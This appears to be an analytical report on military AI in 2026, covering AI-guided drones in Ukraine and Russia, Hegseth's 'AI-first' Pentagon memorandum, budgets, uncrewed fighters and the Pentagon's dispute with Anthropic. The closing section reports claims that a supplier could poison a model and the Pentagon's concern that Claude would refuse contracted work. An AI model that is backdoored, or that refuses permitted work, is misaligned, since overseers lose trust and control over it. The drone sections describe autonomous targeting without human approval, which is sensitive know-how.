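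Russia depends on foreign electronics. Bondar searched a Ukrainian database of captured components and found 705 drone parts that could support AI. Companies based in the United States made 69% of the memory, 57% of the processors and 38% of the sensors, while Chinese companies made less than 9% of the total. The processor count includes every chip that could in theory run AI, so many of these processors may not have been used for it.

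Chinese firms matter more as suppliers of the drone's other parts and as a route for foreign components. United24 Media lists a Chinese motor, rangefinder and power supply in the V2U, and Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. India has been another route. Reporting in 2024 described shipments from India to Russia of servers with $300 million worth of Nvidia chips. Export controls can raise the price of a computer that costs a few hundred dollars, but they are unlikely to keep it out of a country willing to pay several times as much.

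### Ukraine's modules, data and robots

Ukraine buys guidance modules separately from drones. Dozens of manufacturers can fit the same small module, and the army has begun to set separate standards for modules, in line with NATO's, so that it can order them in bulk. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI drones in 2024, and purchases have grown quickly since. One company, NORDA Dynamics, had delivered more than 50,000 lock-on modules by early 2026.

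Ukrainian front-line units order much of their equipment themselves through Brave1, a state-run online marketplace. Between January and April 2026 the defence ministry spent about $330 million there on more than 181,000 drones, ground robots and jamming devices, according to the Greek news site Newsit.

Ukraine also has battlefield data that developers elsewhere would struggle to match, including pictures of Russian vehicles under camouflage, in snow or half destroyed. Delta, the army's digital map, collects drone video, and an AI system called Avengers finds targets in it. Officials can select suitable footage and let companies train their models on it inside a protected military network.

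Ground robots have spread faster than AI, mainly because drones have made it dangerous to drive supplies to the front. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to field 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, and counted over 9,000 robot missions in March. In April President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that robots and aerial drones had captured a Russian position without infantry, and that the defenders had surrendered.

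Most of these machines are remotely controlled, which keeps soldiers out of danger but leaves the decisions to them. According to a photo caption in *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026), an operator with a tablet fires the machine-gun turrets that one Ukrainian commander's units began fielding in 2024, sometimes from a dugout hundreds of metres away. People also remotely drove the robots that attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024.

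The "Army of Robots" initiative is more ambitious. Mykhailo Fedorov, who built up Ukraine's drone programme and was defence minister until Zelenskyy dismissed him in July 2026, announced it on 26 September. It is a private venture, not part of the army, and The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative* reports that Fedorov did not identify the organisation behind it. He wants a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months, and robots to carry out a successful assault without infantry within twelve. Even in today's best-known robot assaults, soldiers have to come in afterwards to hold the ground. The launch video, made with AI, showed people controlling the machines from a safe distance.

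### Testing and human approval in wartime

The war gives some support to Horowitz's view that soldiers reject unreliable weapons. Both armies switched to cable guidance when lock-on software worked badly, and Russia paid to mass-produce the Molniya only after it had done well in combat.

But although a unit is annoyed when its drone misses a tank, a hit on the wrong car may look like a success on video. Russia has kept modifying and using the V2U despite civilian casualties, according to Bondar. In Zaporizhzhia, more testing might only have made things worse, because the drone's makers had trained it to find civilian objects and a more reliable version would have hit the propane tank.

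No outsider knows what reviews a Russian weapon must pass. In March 2026 Moscow published a draft AI law that would set rules on risk and liability for civilian systems. The draft exempts defence and security and proposes no safeguards for military AI.

In March 2025, when CSIS published its study, Ukrainian forces still left the decision to attack to people. Bondar, who wrote the study, told an interviewer that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield (Nover, *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). This reflected practice and immature technology rather than a legal requirement, because Ukrainian law did not define an autonomous weapon. Without a definition, there is no clear point at which a new drone would need a special review.

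By June 2026, AI-guided drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming cut off the pilot, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). ZIR, a Ukrainian company, wants its drones to search a set area and attack what they find without any contact with an operator. Its software can already recognise tanks, infantry, civilian cars and minivans. Depending on how users set it, the software could help a drone avoid civilians or hunt for soldiers in civilian cars.

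Human approval could weaken in Ukraine without the repeal of any rule. Once jamming cuts the link to the operator, nobody can approve a new target, so a drone must either give up or select one without approval. An army could require it to give up, as the Pentagon's 2012 directive did for semi-autonomous drones. Ukraine has strong reasons not to, because it is short of soldiers and would lose many drones that way.

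AI guidance also shortens training. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use an AI-guided drone in half an hour to a day, while learning to fly one manually takes far longer. This helps an exhausted army, but it also lets people with little experience of judging what they see on a screen launch an accurate weapon.

### Russia's partners

Kempkey and colleagues describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. The exchange between Russia and Iran is the best documented. Iran supplied Russia with Shahed drones and the expertise to build them, in a deal worth about $1.75 billion for 6,000 drones, according to leaked documents. Russian engineers improved the drones' navigation and resistance to jamming, and added computer vision to some. The two countries signed a memorandum on AI in 2025. In 2026, reports indicated that Iran had used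 Russian-built versions against the United Arab Emirates, so the improved design seems to have reached Iran.

North Korea has learned from the war by fighting in it. South Korea's intelligence service estimated in April 2025 that Pyongyang had sent about 15,000 soldiers to help Russia and that about 600 had died. The survivors have seen what drones do to infantry. In March 2025, North Korean state media showed Kim Jong Un watching tests of attack drones that it described as equipped with AI, but the tests prove little about the software.

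China is learning from the war without sending troops. Russian and Chinese officials said in February 2024 that they had discussed doctrine for military AI, and Russian engineering students have gone to China to study AI for aircraft engines and robotics. Beijing speaks of limits on fully autonomous weapons, while Moscow wants as few limits as possible.

### Europe, Türkiye and India

Germany's best-known programme is the HX-2, an attack drone that can find its target again after losing contact. Its maker, the Munich company Helsing, announced in February 2025 that it would build 6,000 for Ukraine, and says that a human remains responsible for critical decisions. France set up a defence AI agency, AMIAD, in 2024 with a planned budget of €300 million a year. Poland agreed in May 2025 to buy nearly 10,000 Polish-made Warmate loitering munitions. All three figures are plans or orders and don't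 show how many systems have reached military units.

Türkiye sells drones to much of the world. Baykar, whose drones became famous in the first weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, reported $1.8 billion in exports for 2024. In November 2025 it announced that its uncrewed fighter, the Kızılelma, had shot down a jet-powered target with an air-to-air missile. India's army ordered 480 Nagastra-1 loitering munitions and received the first 120 in June 2024. If the operator calls off an attack, the Nagastra can return and land by parachute, but this safeguard depends on a working radio link.

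### Britain reconsiders the human in the loop

Britain has been the most open in saying that the war may change its rules. Its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in targeting. In February 2026 the Ministry of Defence began to review its rules on autonomous systems because they were outdated, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* ("Autonomous weapons: the United Kingdom opens the door to killing without human control"). Around the start of June the armed forces minister, Al Carns, suggested that exceptional circumstances might require removing people from targeting decisions.

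British officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose the targets, Semafor reported, citing the Financial Times. One of them argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Other NATO members were having similar debates. The official gave a rival's expected behaviour as the reason to relax a safeguard, as theories of the security dilemma predict. Britain was not at war, and nobody was jamming its drones. The official's guess about Russia is plausible after Zaporizhzhia, but British forces would not necessarily gain by doing the same. That depends on whether the weapons can tell soldiers from civilians and how often they go astray.

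That May, a Ukrainian drone hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member, by mistake, possibly because Russian jamming had confused its autonomous systems.

Britain is getting access to battlefield data from Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs and plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, according to Cole and Wilkinson (2026) in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. With this data, Britain will be able to train its software on better material than most countries have. Real footage should make target recognition more accurate, and it could also make tests more realistic if the Ministry of Defence uses some of it for testing.

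The British government has not announced that it will let AI choose targets. According to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, defence minister Luke Pollard said in a parliamentary answer reported in December that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force and that Britain would provide for human involvement in weapons that select and attack targets. But Pollard kept the phrase "context-appropriate", which is as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate" and could cover a commander who approves an area and lets the drones choose targets.

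## The United States orders an "AI-first" military, January to December 2026

The United States told its forces to take more risks with AI a month before Britain began to review its rules on autonomous systems. On 9 January the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, issued *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. In this six-page memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every part of the military to become "AI-first". It was one of three memoranda issued that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for defence contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hegseth gave a speech on the plan three days later.

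### The January memorandum

Hegseth named seven "Pace-Setting Projects" that were to show the rest of the Pentagon how fast it should move:

| Project | Aim |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents help to manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulations keep US forces ahead of enemies that use AI |
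| Open Arsenal | Engineers turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Deterrence relies on "dynamic pressure" instead of fixed deployments |
| GenAI.mil | Three million soldiers and civilian staff get leading American models |
| Enterprise Agents | Offices learn to build AI agents for their own paperwork |

Each project had to report progress monthly and give a first demonstration with real users within six months, by 9 July. Every service, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to pick at least three projects of its own to follow these. Anyone who refused a data request from the Pentagon's AI office had seven days to justify the refusal.

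Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. That may be enough time to check an assistant that drafts emails, but it is very little time to learn how a new model fails when it helps to choose targets, which the Agent Network could involve. Directive 3000.09 would not necessarily require more testing, since it exempts software that only advises people.

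Hegseth wrote under the heading "Speed Wins" that the Pentagon had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how far a model does what people intend, but Hegseth didn't define the word and may have meant it more loosely. He offered no evidence for this comparison of risks and didn't say how unreliable a system would have to be before the Pentagon should hold it back.

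Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He wrote that the Pentagon must eliminate blockers to "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and data sharing. He seems to have counted testing rules among the blockers, because the sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", though it could also mean that he only wanted to remove obstacles to testing.

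To carry this out, Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board cannot waive tests that Congress has written into law, but the wording could cover Directive 3000.09, which is Pentagon policy. Hegseth never mentions the directive, and it is unclear whether the board could waive the directive's senior review without the deputy secretary.

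The Pentagon's choice of metrics may matter as much as the requirements it waives. Hegseth asked for figures on how fast projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions, and future money would depend mainly on usage and mission impact. He asked for no separate count of errors or of harm to civilians. He did also want constant field trials, with feedback "within days not years", and soldiers may find faults that a laboratory misses. But they cannot report faults they cannot see, such as a wrong name on a target list.

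Suppliers lost some influence too. Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A company that signs such a contract cannot forbid a use that the law permits. Under these terms, Google could not have kept its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons. Anthropic refused to drop its limits, which led to its dispute with the Pentagon.

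### A race without a named rival

Hegseth uses the phrase "AI arms race" once, in an instruction to build systems from parts that engineers can swap quickly, and "race" by itself more often. But he names neither China nor Russia, and he attributes the race to the pace of innovation in America's private sector. A classified annex may be more specific.

Hegseth also wrote that the United States already had a lead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team can be careful if it is far ahead, but not if a challenger is close behind. Hegseth may have thought the lead was small, or he may have wanted fewer rules whatever China did. The second explanation has some support, because the order also hurried office software, and Chinese combat drones alone would give little reason to do that.

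The memorandum is strong evidence that talk of a race with rivals can be used to justify looser safeguards, since Hegseth put both in the same paragraph, but it is weak evidence that he was reacting to something a rival did.

### From $13 billion to $1.5 trillion

The amounts quoted for this build-up differ by a factor of more than 100 because they measure different things. The largest, $1.5 trillion, is President Donald Trump's request for all national defence in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The White House (2026) called this an increase of $445 billion, or 42%. The Pentagon's share was $1.45 trillion, according to the Congressional Research Service, 44% more than it received for 2026.

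The Pentagon wanted about $75 billion of that total for drones and defences against them, according to DroneXL (2026), which cited Bloomberg. Of this, $54.6 billion was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the successor to Replicator. That was about 242 times the $225.9 million the group had received for 2026.

That multiple is misleading because the request covered more kinds of spending than the group's 2026 budget did. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brought together "all unmanned efforts", including purchases, training and maintenance. Total spending on drones and counter-drone weapons is a fairer comparison, and it would still have tripled in one year, according to ExecutiveGov.

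The Indian Express reported more than $13 billion for autonomous systems, but that figure must come from an earlier or narrower request, since the 2027 plan for one group is four times as large. If $75 billion was triple the 2026 level, the Pentagon was already spending about $25 billion on drones and counter-drone weapons. Neither amount is a total for military AI. The Pentagon also wanted computing infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service lists $29.5 billion for this as the "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal", while MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* gives $46 billion. The larger figure probably includes items that the smaller one leaves out.

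Only $1 billion of the autonomous warfare group's money was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority, so Republicans would need no Democratic votes. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, explained this choice in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). He said the technology was changing quickly, the increase was partly a one-off, and reconciliation money gave officials more freedom over when to spend it.

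That freedom weakens oversight. The Congressional Research Service notes that when Congress used reconciliation for defence in 2025, it funded some broad purposes and did not publish the usual statement tying each provision to a budget line. Under reconciliation, the armed services committees also do work that normally falls to the appropriations committees. Had Congress agreed to the plan, it would have given less detailed instructions for the largest American investment in autonomous weapons than it normally gives for buying helicopters.

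### What Congress had agreed by December

An authorisation act approves programmes and sets limits, but the Pentagon cannot spend until an appropriation provides the money. By 5 December Congress had passed neither act for fiscal 2027. The sums for the autonomous warfare group stood as follows:

| Stage | Amount | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Received for 2026 | $225.9 million | Enacted |
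| 2027 request, regular budget | $1 billion | Before Congress |
| 2027 request, reconciliation | $53.6 billion | White House had given up on this route |
| Authorisation, House and Senate committee bills | $1 billion in each | Not law |
| Appropriation, House committee bill | $1 billion | Not law |
| Appropriation, Senate committee bill | An additional $3 billion | Not law |

The reconciliation plan had been in trouble for months. In June two senior Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee opposed it, and one of them, Mitch McConnell, said it was "safe to conclude" that there would be no reconciliation bill, according to Defense Daily's *McConnell*. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reported that House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated". In July the House passed a blueprint for reconciliation, but it covered only $60 billion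 for defence, about a sixth of what Trump wanted (Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*).

Then Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, reported that the presumed next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was soon talking about a cap of $1 trillion. Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion from the reconciliation request into their regular bill, including the extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. Even if the group received that in addition to the original $1 billion, it would get about 7% of what the Pentagon had requested for it.

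Trump said in early December that the request "cannot be cut!" On 5 December the budget director, Russell Vought, conceded that reconciliation was no longer a way to get the money and promised to look for "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion*. Stopgap funding was due to expire on 11 December. Representative Joe Courtney expected Congress to extend it into March with exceptions for urgent programmes (Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*). Under stopgap funding the autonomous warfare group will probably have to wait for most of its increase unless it gets an exception.

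Lawmakers added some safeguards to the bills. The Senate committee's version would withhold part of the group's money, and some of Hegseth's travel budget, until the Pentagon delivered reports that earlier laws already required. The House passed its authorisation bill on 22 July. It includes a programme to record and fix AI incidents across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. These records would supply some of the error data that Hegseth did not ask for in January. But the Senate had failed to open debate on its own bill eight days earlier, partly because of a dispute over Trump's military actions in Iran, so both measures stalled along with the rest of the legislation.

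### Uncrewed fighters

The Air Force's uncrewed fighters, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, have safer funding because the Pentagon put it in the regular budget. The Pentagon asked for $2.58 billion, and all three committees whose figures the Congressional Research Service lists supported at least $2.44 billion.

The two models are Anduril's FQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance. Anduril began production in Ohio in March, before it had a production contract. It would not say then how many aircraft it had built or had under contract, and it hoped to raise the factory's capacity to 150 without orders for that many, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins*. On 17 June the Air Force gave both companies production contracts, four months early. Defence Blog's *U.S. Air Force just greenlit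 two robot fighter jets* reported that the Air Force did not disclose how many aircraft it had ordered but wanted more than 150 by the end of the decade. In September the Air Force raised its goal to at least 500 by 2032.

Far fewer aircraft are known to have been delivered. The first Fury built in Ohio left the production line in late July, according to The Aviationist (2026). General Atomics delivered its first Vengeance to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for testing on 18 September, as Defense Daily's *General Atomics Delivers FQ-42 CCA To Creech AFB For Flight Testing* reports. The two companies would have to deliver about 80 aircraft a year between them to reach the planned 500 by the end of 2032, which is possible if the Ohio factory grows as Anduril hopes.

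The Air Force ordered production before it had finished testing. On 15 July, four weeks after the contracts, a prototype Fury fired a live air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), an article for investors, reports that Anduril's Lattice software received the target data and a human operator then authorised the shot. The service did not skip the usual steps before the test, and had been flying the aircraft with an inert missile since February.

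Buying while testing is common in American programmes, and the F-35 also went into production before most of its flight testing was done. If engineers find a serious fault when the Air Force already owns dozens of aircraft, managers may choose to accept it rather than fix it. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*, still considered the programme high-risk. Because there are two designs, a fault in one would not necessarily ground the whole fleet.

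The Air Force says only a human operator can authorise the release of a weapon, which makes the Fury semi-autonomous. This rule depends more on policy than on the airframe, so the Air Force could probably relax it later through a software update. The aircraft would then need the senior review under Directive 3000.09.

The Air Force buys the software that flies these aircraft separately from the aircraft themselves (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). Accounts differ on how many companies are still competing. Novelly (2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*) counted six others, while Primary Ignition names Anduril, Shield AI and RTX's Collins Aerospace as the three finalists. Competition should make it easier to replace software that performs badly, but it also means more combinations of aircraft and software to test.

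### Small drones and swarm software

The Pentagon has been much less open about small attack drones. According to DefenseScoop (2026), officials have said little about the autonomous warfare group's progress since they set it up in 2025. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far it has got beyond the "hundreds" that Replicator had delivered by August 2025.

Hurst described the group as a "pathfinder" that tries out drones with their makers and gives them immediate feedback. It also tests orchestration tools, the Pentagon's term for software that coordinates many drones at once. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, said the group would not buy one model and keep ordering it for years. Buying in small batches suits a technology that changes every few months, as Ukraine's experience shows, but it makes testing harder, because each batch may carry different software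 and the results from one may not apply to the next.

Whitney justified the spending by pointing to Ukraine, where drones fight other drones cheaply and in large numbers. The United States is learning from that war more than reacting to a rival's new weapon, although some of what it is learning comes from Russia's drones.

The sums for uncrewed surface vessels were modest. The Pentagon requested about $430 million, including $50 million through reconciliation. The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to authorise $750 million, and House appropriators offered $280 million.

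Hegseth treats rules as the main cause of delay, but the evidence from Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is mixed. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. GAO blames overly prescriptive requirements for some delays. It also found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered a fast-track route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, and that some finished without producing anything troops could use. It recommended adding a requirement that fast-track programmes begin with technology that already works, and the Pentagon agreed.

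If the auditors are right, checking early that a technology works can speed up delivery, at least in these programmes. That would be evidence against the theory that safety slows delivery. A board that waives such checks to save time could lose time instead.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon reorganised its drone programmes repeatedly during the year. In late 2025 it had moved Replicator's successor to Special Operations Command. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a new command for robotic warfare under a four-star general (Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). At the start of July Hegseth created a single manager for both offensive and defensive uncrewed systems, who reports directly to the department's leadership (Williams (2026), in *Under new management*).

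On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech to troops at Quantico, Virginia. Most combatant commands direct forces in operations, while the Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and buy equipment. The new command would have "service-like authorities", so it would do some of both. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Hegseth as saying, "We will fuse procurement with operations at scale." Hegseth cited Ukraine's ability to adapt rather than a Chinese programme.

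Project Agincourt is preparing for the command's creation. It is named after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army. The office of the uncrewed-systems manager runs the project under Owen West, a former Goldman Sachs energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Hegseth also set up Project Meridian to study the future of warfare and identify gaps in American capability, with a report due on 28 January 2027. Its leaders are Elon Musk, the former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, who founded Anduril. Luckey knows the subject well, but his company sells uncrewed fighters and could benefit from the project's findings.

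A command that both buys and uses drones could catch bad ones sooner, because the people who choose a weapon would also have to fight with it. Horowitz's argument about commanders' incentives would also apply to purchasing. But the same general would be responsible for buying quickly and for judging whether the purchases worked. An independent tester would be more likely to report a fault that harms civilians but not the drone's operators.

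Outside experts doubted the design for other reasons. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project* quotes two who spoke to the news site Defense One. John Ferrari, a retired general, thought nobody on stage with Hegseth at an October panel knew how to build such a command. Mark Cancian of CSIS preferred an agency that would develop drones and hand them to the services. He thought it would be "a very bad idea" for a distant headquarters to run all drone operations, because drones have to work closely with the troops around them.

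The start-up money was another problem because it was supposed to come from the doubtful reconciliation bill (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

West and Strasiser pressed on with a memorandum on 30 November. It set a deadline of 4 December to tell the services to create careers in robotics, and one of 31 December to consult Congress about the command's powers. Vincent notes that a new combatant command needs legislation. If Congress passed none, West and Strasiser wrote, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could therefore build much of the organisation without a vote, though probably not the full command he announced. Support in Congress looked tenuous by then, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

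### Whether the growth is abnormal

Trump's request would easily pass the American half of Wallace's test for an arms race, which requires military spending to grow by more than 10% a year after inflation, but Congress may approve less. National defence received about $1.06 trillion in 2026, if the White House's figures are right. The House's authorisation bill would allow $1.15 trillion, an increase of about 9% before inflation, which is below the threshold. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defence appropriations subcommittee, expected a total closer to $1 trillion, which could mean no growth at all (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

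The result changes without the roughly $150 billion that Congress added through reconciliation in 2025, most of which the Pentagon assigned to 2026. The regular budget alone was about $0.9 trillion, and it would grow by about a tenth under Coons's forecast and by more than a quarter under the House bill. A permanent rise of that size would matter more to China's planners than a single year of high spending.

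Wallace's test also requires at least one other state to increase its military spending as fast, and China's announced budget has risen by only about 7% a year since 2023. The increases must also result from competition. Trump cited competition in December, when he said he wanted $1.5 trillion "because China and other countries are developing at an enormous pace" (Fakti.bg's *Trump calls for $1.5 trillion for the US military*). The same week, Hegseth asked Congress to help American companies "leapfrog in superintelligence or risk peril" (Yeni Safak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*). Both were asking for money, however, and the request also covered a new battleship and missiles to replace those fired at Iran.

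On these figures, the United States and China are not in an arms race by Wallace's definition, though autonomous weapons could be an exception. Even $1 billion would more than quadruple the autonomous warfare group's budget, and the Senate's extra $3 billion could raise it almost eighteenfold. Part of that rise comes from moving existing programmes into the group, and China publishes no comparable figure.

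## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use, 2026

Hegseth's January order to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic, a supplier it already relied on. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's general-purpose language model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

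### Two limits on paper

The fullest public account of the negotiations is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which quotes both sides' emails. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, citing The New York Times, reports that the original 25 pages of restrictions shrank to two conditions. These barred the military from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

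Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either condition. It could not see what military users typed into Claude, or alter or switch off a copy it had delivered. If a unit had connected Claude to an autonomous weapon, the company might never have found out. A developer can, however, train a model to refuse certain tasks before delivering it, and the difference between control before and after delivery became important in court.

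The Pentagon had accepted both limits for about two years. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its records show no concern before March 2026 that the company was a supply-chain risk.

Some accounts trace the dispute to the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The military reportedly used Claude in the raid, and Anthropic reportedly asked how. The question made officials more suspicious, but it cannot have started the dispute, because the Pentagon had demanded "all lawful uses" months earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to how the military had used its tools in the operation officials complained about.

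### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Both threats are hard to believe at once, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

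The Pentagon also offered, as a compromise, to acknowledge in writing the laws and policies that already restrict mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic said the offer came with "legalese" that would let the military disregard the limits, and Amodei rejected it on 26 February.

The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. No American company had received that label before, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

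Officials wrote up their reasons afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, produced a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic soon shrank to a ban on using its products in defence contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon, as Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business impact than feared*. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave the military and its contractors 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from that work. She would consider exemptions for critical missions with no viable alternative.

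Davies reissued the order on 2 April and moved the deadline to 29 September. The new version no longer calls Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). This is probably because a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin (2026), had blocked the designation in an order that also took effect on 2 April.

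The Air Force set an earlier deadline. On 9 July its research laboratory told contractors to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. In mid-July the Air Force sent many of the largest military contractors a letter with the same removal deadline, covering software for weapons and control systems. Contractors that failed to comply risked losing all their business with the Pentagon, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

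Within a month, the same contractors learned that they could ignore the letter for now. Hindustan Times adds that the outcome of the lawsuits could change the instruction again. So the reversal looks more like legal caution than a change of mind about the limits suppliers set on use. It also spared contractors a difficult search, because a company may not know which of the programs it buys rely on Claude.

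### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation made under the other law on 25 September by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the laws differ.

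| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
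| Right to respond first | The government had to allow it | A response afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation and wider ban unlawful | Exclusion from Pentagon work lawful |

The government changed its argument in the California case. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not access a delivered model, the government argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. This is at least technically possible, but the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version before the military uses it, and Michael's memorandum did not explain why those tests would miss a poisoned model. Lin found the decision arbitrary, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

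In Washington, Anthropic lost because the law applied there does not require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that training Claude to refuse some tasks, which Anthropic admits it does, counts as manipulating the product, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse work the military thought its contract allowed.

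Katsas wrote that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the law in her case. But the two courts disagree about why the government acted, and the record has evidence for both views. The Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and punished the company only after it refused the new term. But Michael's memorandum lists the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

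Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Under the majority's reading, according to National Law Review, a software company that can send updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay might also count as a risk.

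In October a Pentagon spokesperson said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was still testing the company's Mythos model that summer.

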